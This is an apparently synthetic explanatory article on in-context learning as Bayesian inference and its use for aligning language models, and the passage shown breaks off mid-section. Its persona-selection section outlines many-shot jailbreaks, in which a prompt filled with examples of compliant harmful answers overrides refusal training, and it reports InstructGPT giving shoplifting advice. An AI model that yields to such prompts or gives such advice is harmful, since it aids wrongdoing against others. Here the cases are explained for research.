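# In-context learning as implicit inference, and its use to align language models with human values

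## How a prompt changes what a fixed model does

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from the contents of its prompt, while the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. In-context alignment uses this effect by adding principles or a few examples of good answers to the prompt, so that the model's answers better fit human values or preferences. Shallow Review's *Inference-time*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, describes the field's aim as finding which "runtime guidelines, rules, or examples" lead to better behaviour.

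Researchers disagree about how a prompt changes what a fixed model does. Some think the model treats the prompt as evidence about the text it has to continue, and infers the topic, task or type of speaker roughly by Bayes' rule. Others think it mostly imitates the form of what the prompt contains. If three careful answers about medicine lead the model to infer a careful speaker, its next answer about money should be careful too. If the model only copies form, that answer may resemble the examples only in length and layout.

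### Predicting text and answering requests

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights until the tokens that occur in a large collection of text get high probability. It minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to the true token at position t and the sum runs over all positions.

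A base model has had only this training. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer requests, often using human preferences between answers as well. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compared the base model GPT-3 with a tuned version called InstructGPT. Both models received a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon and took pictures. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 as guessing how the prompt would continue if it were "text on a random webpage". On such a page, one request in a list is a fair sign that another follows, so GPT-3's output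 was a reasonable prediction, even though it was useless as an answer.

Tuning a model to answer questions does not by itself give it good values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to a question about stealing from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 produced more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave shoplifting advice. The researchers chose this prompt to expose the weakness, which they attributed to prioritizing helpfulness to the user in the training data.

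OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked outputs, and a separate model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed the language model toward outputs that this second model scored highly. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 also had a prompt with examples of instruction-following, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The prompt therefore raised GPT-3's share of wins from 15% to 29% without changing its weights, but InstructGPT still won most comparisons.

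Developers still distinguish between base and tuned models, but the distinction is less clear than it was. Microsoft AI (2026) says the early stages of training give its base model broad predictive competence and knowledge, while later training shapes its conduct. But many developers now add a "mid-training" stage before any tuning, and its data can include text formatted as instructions and answers. According to its release notes, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is a checkpoint trained without instruction data, which its developers published separately from the model they call "Base". A recent "base" model used in an experiment may therefore have already been trained on many assistant-style exchanges.

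### Instructions and demonstrations

In-context learning became prominent with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the 175-billion-parameter model on dozens of tasks without changing its weights. The prompt held no worked examples in the "zero-shot" setting, one in the "one-shot" setting, and as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100, in the "few-shot" setting. Three of the results, in per cent correct, show how large and how uneven the effect of the examples could be.

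| Test | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

The examples for WebQuestions were other questions with their answers, so they are unlikely to have supplied the facts the model needed. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unusual for GPT-3, and that the examples let it adapt. LAMBADA is a clearer case. The missing word always ends a sentence, but a model that predicts text has no way to detect this, so it also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. The few-shot prompt presented the task as filling in a blank, and GPT-3 inferred from several examples that the answer should be exactly one word. It did worse with one example than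 with none, perhaps because one example is too few to establish the pattern, but the layout of the prompt also changed, which may have affected the result.

Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Researchers have since proposed several theories. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), lists accounts based on copying circuits, regression, a hidden form of gradient descent, and Bayesian inference of a latent concept (the unobserved topic, task or type of speaker behind a text).

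A prompt can convey values through instructions or demonstrations. A value instruction states a principle, such as "be respectful" or "put the user's safety first". A demonstration is a worked example, usually a question with its answer, that leaves the principle unstated. Instructions are short and people can check them, but they work only to the extent that training has linked their words to the intended behaviour, and they can be vague. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which leaves even a person unsure what the table should contain. Demonstrations settle such details, but they also include details unrelated to the value. An answer that shows honesty also has a particular length, tone, layout and subject, and nothing in it indicates that honesty is the feature to copy.

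A model's training also affects how strongly an instruction steers it. Ouyang and colleagues had their models continue sentences, some of them offensive, and measured how toxic the continuations were. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, this advantage disappeared. With an instruction to be biased, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 of equal size. The tuning had made InstructGPT more responsive to a stated value, whether the instruction was to be respectful or biased.

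### The assistant prompt of 2021

Before tuned assistants were common, researchers seriously considered using a long prompt to make a model act as an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations before each user's question to base models from the AI company Anthropic, which had 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The conversations totaled 4,600 words and showed an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote them quickly, before any of the tests existed.

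To measure the prompt's effect, the team wrote about 200 pairs of responses and checked which response in each pair a model assigned higher probability. With the prompt, models assigned higher probability to the better response more often, and larger models improved more. The prompt also helped on questions about harm, although none of its 14 conversations contained a refusal for the models to copy. This is an early hint that the models were inferring how the assistant would behave rather than imitating examples, but a polite register may be enough to make a harmless response more probable.

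The team also reported that the prompt reduced toxic output, and more so in larger models. But the researchers gave the prompted models each test sentence inside a request for help completing it in a "non-toxic" way, and gave the unprompted models only the sentence. This weakens the evidence, because the drop in toxicity combines the effect of the 14 demonstrations with that of an explicit instruction to avoid toxicity. The prompt also made small models worse at writing code and the two largest slightly better.

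A 4,600-word prompt takes up space and computation every time the model runs. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, on the 14 conversations would avoid this, but it has a different effect. Prompting uses P(X | C), the probability of a text X given the context C, while fine-tuning changes P(X) itself. In the paper's toy example, a model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 gives very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model trained on the same list becomes good at counting, but does not give high probability to 64 at the start of a new text.

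Askell and colleagues therefore introduced "context distillation", which trains a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it would give with the prompt. They put the prompt before passages from ordinary training text and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, ran the 52-billion-parameter model on them, and stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each position. They then trained models that did not see the prompt to match those probabilities, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prompted model's P(X | C) and the new model's P(X). This divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the second gives lower probability to what the first makes likely. Contractors chose the distilled model's replies over the prompted model's in 46% of comparisons, close to the 50% that would mean no difference.

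Developers now make assistants by methods other than these two. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the 2021 prompt as a way to get a "rudimentary" assistant, and companies such as Anthropic now add fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues had expected prompts to fall short because a model might only imitate honest-sounding people in its training text. It might then imply, for example, that it could book a flight.

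Context distillation has lasted better. The 2021 method trains a model on text it didn't write, but in use the model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student model write its own response without the prompt, while a teacher that has the prompt supplies the target probabilities for each token. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) for medical questions. Accuracy was 68.4% without the prompt, 72.2% with it, 75.2% after the older kind of distillation and 76.7% after the new kind. Both distilled models had trained on questions from the same dataset as the test questions, which may explain why they did better than the prompted model they were meant to imitate.

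### What "value alignment" refers to

Experimenters use the phrase for at least three different targets, and a prompt can hit one and miss another.

The 2021 prompt targeted an assistant's general conduct, which Askell and colleagues summed up as "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for missing details. An honest one is accurate, suitably uncertain, and truthful about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offence and refuses to assist with dangerous acts. The usual test is whether human judges prefer the answers. Askell and colleagues concede that the criteria conflict and that ideas of harm differ between people and cultures.

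A named value, such as respect, equality or loyalty, is narrower. The test is whether answers express more of the value when the prompt names or demonstrates it, and passing it does not show that expressing more of the value is good. By this measure, the InstructGPT models that became more toxic when asked to were steered well.

A prompt can also aim for the values of a particular group, such as a country, a religious community or a political party. It succeeds if the model's answers match what members of the group say or choose. Every tuned model already leans toward some group. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its contractors and of the researchers who instructed them. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. New contractors who had supplied no training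 data liked the model about as much, which is somewhat reassuring, though they came from similar sources. Ouyang and colleagues thought one system could not satisfy everyone's preferences, and suggested models that people could prompt to represent different groups.

### The prompt as evidence

An invented example illustrates the Bayesian account. Suppose a model's training text came from many types of speaker, one of them a cautious adviser who mentions risks and recommends seeing a professional. Before any prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.01, called the *prior*, to the latent concept "the speaker is a cautious adviser". The prompt then presents demonstrations, each a question with a careful answer. The *likelihood* is the probability of a demonstration under a given concept. Suppose each demonstration is four times as likely if the speaker is a cautious adviser as if not.

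Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of the concept once the demonstrations are in:

P(concept | demonstrations) = P(demonstrations | concept) × P(concept) / P(demonstrations)

The calculation is easier with odds. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and each demonstration multiplies them by four. After three demonstrations the odds are 64 to 99, a probability of 64/163, or about 0.39.

To produce text, a model has to forecast the next item. The *posterior predictive* is this forecast, averaged over concepts in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Suppose a cautious adviser would recommend a doctor with probability 0.9, and any other speaker would do so with probability 0.2. After three demonstrations, the posterior probability of the cautious adviser is 0.39, so the forecast probability of recommending a doctor is 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.2, or about 0.47.

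| Demonstrations | Posterior for "cautious adviser" | Probability that the next answer recommends a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The first two demonstrations barely change the output and the next two change it a great deal, so an experimenter who stopped at two might conclude that examples do not work. A rarer concept needs more demonstrations. With a prior of 0.0001, the posterior passes one half only at the seventh demonstration. The calculation is valid only if the demonstrations are independent of each other once the type of speaker is fixed, so five near-copies of one dialogue would provide much less evidence than five separate dialogues.

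An instruction about values works the same way, but as a single, stronger piece of evidence. If a sentence asking for cautious advice is a thousand times more likely to precede a cautious adviser's answers than anyone else's, it raises the probability of a cautious adviser from 0.01 to 0.91, about as much as the five demonstrations did together.

Fine-tuning changes the starting point for this inference. *The persona selection model* applies this idea to personas, the consistent types of speaker that a model can write as. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, later training shifts that distribution toward a particular assistant, and the prompt shifts it again during use. Marks and colleagues explain "many-shot jailbreaks" in these terms. These attacks fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and a model trained to refuse begins to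 comply. On their reading, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything, and they outweigh the low prior that training gave to such an assistant. The Bayesian claim is that a network's outputs change with the prompt roughly as they would if it stored a table of speakers and probabilities, which doesn't require the network to actually store one.

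## In-context learning as inference of a hidden concept

The cautious-adviser calculation started with a given prior and likelihood. Language models are trained only to predict the next token, and few documents look like a prompt, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn anything that works like a prior or a likelihood. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proved that it would under certain conditions. Zhou and colleagues credit them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning.

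### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues start from an artificial process that generates documents. For each document, the process first draws a latent concept θ from a prior p(θ). The concept sets the rules of a hidden Markov model, which then generates the text. The model moves through a series of states that the reader never sees. The probability of each state depends only on the one before it, and each state emits a token. In short biographies, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", usually in that order. A different concept would give the states a different typical order.

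To predict such documents well, a model has to infer each document's concept from its opening sentences. Xie and colleagues argue that in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt. In their example, the prompt gives "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". A model that recognises the biography concept continues with "Polish".

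Unlike a biography, a prompt joins unrelated examples, which makes it an improbable text even under the right concept. After "German", a biography goes on to an occupation, and hardly ever to "Mahatma Gandhi". The standard theorems on how a posterior converges to the truth typically assume independent observations from the distribution the learner has modelled, so they don't cover this case.

### Why the wrong concepts drop out

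Let S be the n examples in the prompt, x the new question and y a possible answer. A model that has learned the document distribution perfectly gives y the probability

p(y | S, x) = ∫ p(y | S, x, θ) p(θ | S, x) dθ

This is the posterior predictive again, with an integral over all concepts in place of the two types of speaker.

By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to p(S, x | θ) p(θ). Write θ₀ for the concept that produced the examples, and divide by p(S, x | θ₀). That number is the same for every answer, so dividing by it doesn't change which answer comes out on top. The result is

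p(y | S, x) ∝ ∫ p(y | S, x, θ) exp(n·rₙ(θ)) p(θ) dθ

where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [ p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ₀) ]

rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example, which measures how much better or worse θ explains the prompt than θ₀ does. For θ₀ itself, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the factor exp(n·rₙ) stays at 1 however long the prompt gets. If rₙ settles at a negative number for a wrong concept, that concept's factor shrinks exponentially. At r = −0.5, it is 0.61 after one example, 0.08 after five and 0.007 after ten. In the cautious-adviser example, r was −log 4, or about −1.39, so each demonstration divided the wrong concept's relative weight by four.

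### The cost of joining unrelated examples

Unlike the adviser's demonstrations, which were independent once the type of speaker was fixed, examples in a prompt are dependent under a hidden Markov model, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next. To handle this, Xie and colleagues place a delimiter, such as a line break, between examples. They show that the prompt's likelihood is then roughly the product of the examples' likelihoods, with a bounded error at each delimiter.

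The error can favour a wrong concept. Suppose one concept were "list of famous people". It would predict the nationalities badly, but it would give the jump from one person to the next a higher probability than the biography concept does. The evidence inside each example has to outweigh that advantage. This is the distinguishability condition, which must hold for every θ other than θ₀:

Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ KLⱼ(θ₀ ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

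k is the number of tokens in an example, and KLⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the j-th token, given the tokens before it in the example, and the distribution θ predicts. The left side is the information one example gives against θ. On the right, ε_delim bounds how much better a wrong concept can account for the delimiters, and ε_start bounds the error from starting every example afresh.

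If the condition holds, then by the theorem, as n grows without limit, the model's most likely answer becomes the most likely answer under the distribution that produced the prompt, and in that limit no predictor makes fewer errors than the model.

Both sides of the inequality are measured per example, so adding examples doesn't help a prompt that fails it, since each new example adds another join. Longer examples can help because they add terms only to the left side. Every token contributes a term, including those in the questions, so the choice of questions also provides evidence about the task. Some wrong concepts may be too similar to θ₀ to meet the condition, but then their predictions are similar too. Xie and colleagues prove that in this case, under further assumptions, the extra error falls roughly as 1/k.

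The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The prompt's concept θ₀ is one of the concepts in the pretraining distribution.
- The model has fitted that distribution exactly.
- Only certain hidden states emit the delimiter, and the probabilities of reaching those states have fixed bounds.
- Examples in the prompt begin roughly as text begins after a delimiter in pretraining. The permitted difference is smaller when the best answer is only slightly more likely than the second best.
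- Under θ₀ every hidden state can follow every other and every token can occur, so the prompt never has probability zero. The prior covers the whole family of concepts.
- All examples have the same length.

The first assumption matters most for values. If no writer in the training text reasons from a given set of principles, the theorem doesn't establish whether examples of that reasoning will work. The theorem also covers only the most probable answer, in the limit of infinitely many examples. A model could satisfy it and still give a worse answer substantial probability, and that answer could then be chosen, because programs usually draw answers at random from the model's distribution.

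### The GINC experiment

Trained networks only approximate the distribution they learn from, so Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset, GINC, to test whether the networks behave as the theorem predicts. It has five concepts and 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, with vocabularies of 50, 100 or 150 meaningless symbols. They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The prompts held 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. The correct answer was always the most likely one, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

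The researchers then changed the data in three ways, and in-context learning failed each time. First, they pretrained a transformer on documents from a single concept, and extra examples no longer raised its accuracy. Second, they pretrained on text with random transitions, which contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no concepts. This failure rules out the idea that the GINC models succeeded merely because their pretraining data contained all the transitions in a prompt. Third, they kept the normal pretraining but drew the prompts from five new concepts. The model could not learn these from examples, which fits the assumption that the prompt's concept must occur in pretraining.

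Larger transformers did better. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 64 examples of 10 tokens.

| Vocabulary | Transformer, 4 layers | Transformer, 12 layers | Transformer, 16 layers | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.2 | 81.2 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| 100 | 67.4 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 95.8 |
| 150 | 92.8 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 99.2 |

With 50 symbols, the 12-layer and 16-layer models had the same validation loss of 1.33, so they predicted unseen documents equally well on average. Xie and colleagues take the rise from 81.2% to 84.7% as a sign that size can improve in-context learning even when the loss stays the same. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95% intervals overlap (±7.1 points for the first figure and ±3.4 for the second) and the larger model did no better with 150 symbols. The gap between transformers and LSTMs is clearer. With 50 symbols, the LSTM predicted documents slightly worse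 than the larger transformers (a loss of 1.35) but scored at least 11 points higher on the prompts.

Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set. These differences don't refute the theory, because the hidden state carries over between examples, which would make even an exact Bayesian predictor somewhat sensitive to order. But they show that four examples can be far from the limit the theorem describes.

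In one version of GINC, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, the model was less accurate with a few examples than with none, but its accuracy recovered as more were added. GPT-3 had shown the same dip on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt lowers accuracy until the examples provide enough evidence to offset this.

### Which prior a network learns

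A network trained on more than five concepts may succeed on new ones. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of D tasks and varied D. In the simplest setting, each task is an urn that holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. A sequence lists draws from one urn, with each ball returned before the next draw, and the network predicts the next ball.

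They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors that differ only in their priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers just the D urns used in training, so it infers which of those urns the draws probably came from. The generalising predictor's prior covers every possible urn. It gives the probability that the next ball is of a given type as (times that type was seen + 1) / (draws so far + number of types). When the draws come from a new urn, the memorising predictor still bases its forecast on the training urns that fit them best, while the generalising predictor learns the new urn's proportions.

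Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate D, networks first generalised, then switched to memorising with more training. The same pattern appeared in linear regression and in a classification task. Given this pattern, the failure on unseen concepts in GINC is to be expected with a training set of five concepts, and it may be weak evidence about a model trained on far more varied text.

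Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern as a second layer of Bayesian inference, which runs over the course of training and weighs the two predictors against each other. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data. C is a penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The network's forecast is a mixture that gives the memorising predictor the weight 1/(1 + e^−η) and the generalising predictor the rest. Early in training the penalty outweighs the better fit, so the simpler, generalising predictor gets more weight. This reverses later, unless there are so many tasks that the penalty is very large or ΔL very small. With three fitted constants per setting, the formula explained on average 97% of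 the variance in the regression networks' forecasts. Wider networks behaved as if the penalty were smaller and memorised more.

Other researchers had called the generalising behaviour non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the D tasks the network was trained on. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian under a wider prior and a preference for simplicity, and that the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian. This is reasonable, but a theorist who chooses the prior after seeing the behaviour can call many behaviours Bayesian.

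### Comparisons with exact posteriors

A stricter test fixes the prior in advance and calculates the correct forecast. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call these tests "Bayesian wind tunnels". Each uses a task with an exact posterior and far too many possible cases for a network to memorise. In one, every sequence has its own random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network receives some of the pairs and predicts the output matched to a new input. The correct forecast spreads probability evenly over the unused outputs. After 16 pairs, four outputs are left, so the forecast's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, should be log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

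A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. In a second task, it had to track the hidden state of a Markov model with five states. Its error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps, so the procedure it learned mostly carries over to longer sequences. This task is easier than Xie and colleagues' in one respect, because a header at the start of each sequence gave the Markov model's transition and emission probabilities, which a network trained on GINC has to infer.

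The type of network mattered too. LSTMs did well on the matching task but failed on the hidden Markov task, with an error of 0.41 bits, even though they had beaten transformers on GINC. How closely a network follows Bayes' rule evidently depends on the task and training as well as its design.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made the network infer what kind of rule produced each sequence. Half of the sequences used an arbitrary matching of 16 symbols, and half used a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. There are only 16 rotations but about 2 × 10¹³ matchings, so a few pairs that fit a rotation are strong evidence for one. Starting from even odds, the posterior for "rotation" is 0.94 after two consistent pairs and 0.995 after three. They ran similar tests with other kinds of rule and with labels reshuffled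 for every sequence. The table shows the average error in entropy, in bits.

| Rule to recognise | Numbers as tokens | Labels reshuffled each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (add a constant) | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Symbols swap in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Swaps in pairs or cycles of three | 0.077 | 0.076 |

The networks failed completely whenever recognising the rule required arithmetic on labels that were reshuffled for each sequence, even though reshuffling makes no difference to Bayes' rule and, for rotations, each sequence had a header that decoded the labels. A model 112 times as large, with 316 million parameters, still had an error of 1.17 bits. When arbitrary labels kept their meaning across sequences, the error was only 0.009 bits. The networks also failed on rules of the form ax + b with ordinary numbers, and a ninefold increase in size did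 not help.

A network can thus be almost perfectly Bayesian about one kind of evidence and miss another kind entirely, depending on whether it learned in training to compute the feature that separates the hypotheses. Value demonstrations could have a similar limit. If a model can't distinguish honest answers from merely confident ones, more examples of honesty won't move its posterior toward an honest speaker.

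Failing in the way Bayes' rule predicts is stronger evidence of Bayesian inference than matching the correct forecast on familiar data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values that follow separate random processes. They then scrambled the symbols' labels, so that the test sequences came from outside the training family. A Bayesian predictor limited to the training family can never fully adapt, because no pair of separate processes fits the scrambled data. Feder and Urbanke calculated that its loss would stay 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor given the true source. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits per token, and the Bayesian predictor's was 2.299 on the same sequences.

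The researchers made three other predictions of this type in advance, and all three held for the transformers. One concerned sequences in which a rule changed partway through. The Bayesian predictor's extra loss should be twice as large when both processes change as when only one does. The predicted value was 0.345 bits, and the measured value was 0.350. The researchers point out that any predictor that treats the two processes separately and in the same way would show this doubling. They also caution that equal losses do not prove that a network computes a posterior internally.

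Transformers had more difficulty with structure they had to discover. When the pairing of labels with values changed from sequence to sequence, two-layer transformers did no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training came within about 0.002 bits of the full Bayesian predictor after 1,024 tokens.

### Reading and steering the posterior

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use "Bayes-filtered transformer" for any transformer trained on data from a process that first draws a latent task from a prior and then generates a sequence from that task. The usual training loss is lowest when the network's predictions match the posterior predictive, so with unlimited data and capacity and perfect training, the network would reproduce it exactly. A real network only approximates it, which raises the question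 of what prior and posterior its behaviour implies.

A single forecast can't settle this. Suppose two models both give a probability of 0.5 that the next answer recommends a doctor. One assigns all its probability to a speaker who recommends a doctor half the time. The other splits its probability evenly between a speaker who always does and one who never does. After one answer that recommends a doctor, the first model stays at 0.5 and the second moves to 1, so the difference shows up only in longer runs of output.

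Aswadi and colleagues use this to estimate the posterior. They generate a long continuation of a prompt with the network, estimate which task would have produced the finished sequence, and repeat. The spread of the estimates approximates the posterior, and the same procedure with an empty prompt approximates the prior. They tried the method on a network trained on tosses of coins with unknown bias. Given 32 tosses with 5 heads, the estimates closely followed the exact posterior. The method also reproduced the shift from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grew. But in one regression test with an unfamiliar prompt, the recovered posterior matched neither reference predictor, and they could not tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch. They say it is unknown whether the method works for large language models. One experiment they propose is to train a small network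 on a mixture of personas and track its posterior as it receives examples of bad behaviour.

If the network's forecast really is a posterior predictive, choosing a prompt becomes a matter of moving the posterior. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, score each continuation with a utility function and write the expected utility of a prompt z as

J(z) = ∫ μ(θ; z) p(θ | z) dθ

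where μ(θ; z) is the average score of the continuations that latent task θ would produce after z. If the score is 1 when an answer recommends a doctor and 0 otherwise, J is the probability of a recommendation from the cautious-adviser example. The formula also implies a ceiling. An average can't exceed its largest term, so no prompt can score higher than the best latent task in the prior would after that prompt. In such a model, prompting can select good behaviour but can't create behaviour that no latent task contains. The formula is exact only for the idealised network.

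### From synthetic sources to natural text

One part of the theory does not depend on hidden Markov models. For any distribution of text, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the true probability of the next token given everything before it. If hidden causes such as topic, genre or author shape the text, that probability is an average over the causes, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Pretraining on natural text therefore pushes a model toward Bayesian forecasts. How close a given model gets and which causes it infers are empirical questions. The argument does not establish that the speaker's values will be among those causes, since layout or the type of website may predict the next words just as well.

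The distinguishability condition remains a guide to what should help in-context learning: informative examples, natural transitions between them, and a task that the training text contains. Xie and colleagues note that fine-tuning models on text in a prompt format improves their performance without examples, which is consistent with natural transitions helping. A prompt may be less unnatural for recent base models trained on such text than it was for GPT-3.

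Nobody can write down the theorem's prior over concepts for web text, or check whether a particular moral outlook is in the family of concepts. Treating such an outlook as a concept θ is an analogy, and nobody has measured whether wrong outlooks are ruled out at the exponential rate the theorem gives for wrong concepts. Models trained on natural text may also handle unseen concepts better than models trained on GINC. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could handle some of them by combining familiar parts, such as a known subject and a known sentence structure. A model might then handle an unusual set of values if each value had appeared separately in its training data, though no GINC experiment tests this.

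From their results, Feder and Urbanke expect a language model to keep incurring a penalty on text unlike anything in its training, however long the prompt is. They also expect that when a text changes partway through, the model should adapt only as fast as a predictor that assumes nothing ever changes. If a prompt opened with many careless answers and then switched to careful ones, the careful ones would, on this view, be slow to take effect. They expect the correspondence with Bayes' rule to fail where the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, which may well be true of the web.

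Large pretrained models are less exact than purpose-trained ones, even on a wind-tunnel task. On the swapping task, GPT-4o's entropy differed from the correct value by 0.60 bits, compared with 0.011 bits for Dalal and colleagues' small transformer. However, Dalal and colleagues had not trained GPT-4o on the task and had to estimate its forecasts from the five most likely tokens. For ordinary text there is no correct posterior to compare with, so researchers have to look for properties that any Bayesian predictor would have.

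## Whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

Two such properties hold when data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A Bayesian predictor ignores the order of exchangeable data, and its forecast stays the same on average when it adds data it has generated itself. Coin flips are exchangeable, as are unrelated demonstrations of careful advice, but the messages in a conversation are not, because each reply depends on what came before it.

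### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and a learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After k heads in n flips, the posterior is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The forecast probability of heads on the next flip is the mean of this posterior, (k + 1)/(n + 2). With 7 heads in 10 flips, it is 8/12, or about 0.67. Only the counts enter the formula, so the order of the flips does not affect the forecast.

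Now let the learner imagine an eleventh flip by drawing from its own forecast, and treat the result as data. With probability 8/12 the imagined flip is heads, and the next forecast rises to 9/13. With probability 4/12 it is tails, and the next forecast falls to 8/13. The average is

8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 104/156 = 8/12

Even if the learner imagined a thousand flips, its average forecast would still be 8/12, as it should be, since imagined flips contain no information about the coin. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is a martingale, so researchers call this the martingale property. A model lacks this property if, for example, its forecast of heads rises from 0.67 to 0.75 after an imagined head but stays at 0.67 after an imagined tail. Its average forecast then rises to 0.72 without any new evidence.

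Ignoring order is a stronger requirement than the martingale property. By de Finetti's theorem, a model that treats an endless sequence as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden parameter. The martingale property alone does not guarantee this. A rule that gives recent flips more weight can have the property even though it is sensitive to order. The rule that forecasts the observed frequency, here 7/10, also has the property, since 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7. The martingale test can therefore rule out that a model is exactly Bayesian but cannot confirm it.

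Researchers who call in-context learning Bayesian can mean different things. The strictest claim is that a model's forecasts follow Bayes' rule exactly. A looser claim is that the forecasts are close enough to a Bayesian's to lose little accuracy. A third claim, about mechanism, is that the network represents a posterior internally and uses it to produce its forecasts. A model could forecast well without representing a posterior, or represent one and use it badly.

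### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the strictest claim. They write the martingale property as

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁ … Zₙ)

Bayes' rule requires that, given the same n observations, a model's forecast for the next item equal its forecast for the item k places ahead, averaged over everything it might generate in between. Falck and colleagues motivate this requirement with a drug trial of 100 patients, of whom 50 have finished. If the company has a model generate the missing 50 results and this changes the model's average forecast, the model has made up evidence about the drug. They call this an "introspective hallucination".

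They used three kinds of synthetic data, for which they could calculate what a Bayesian would do:

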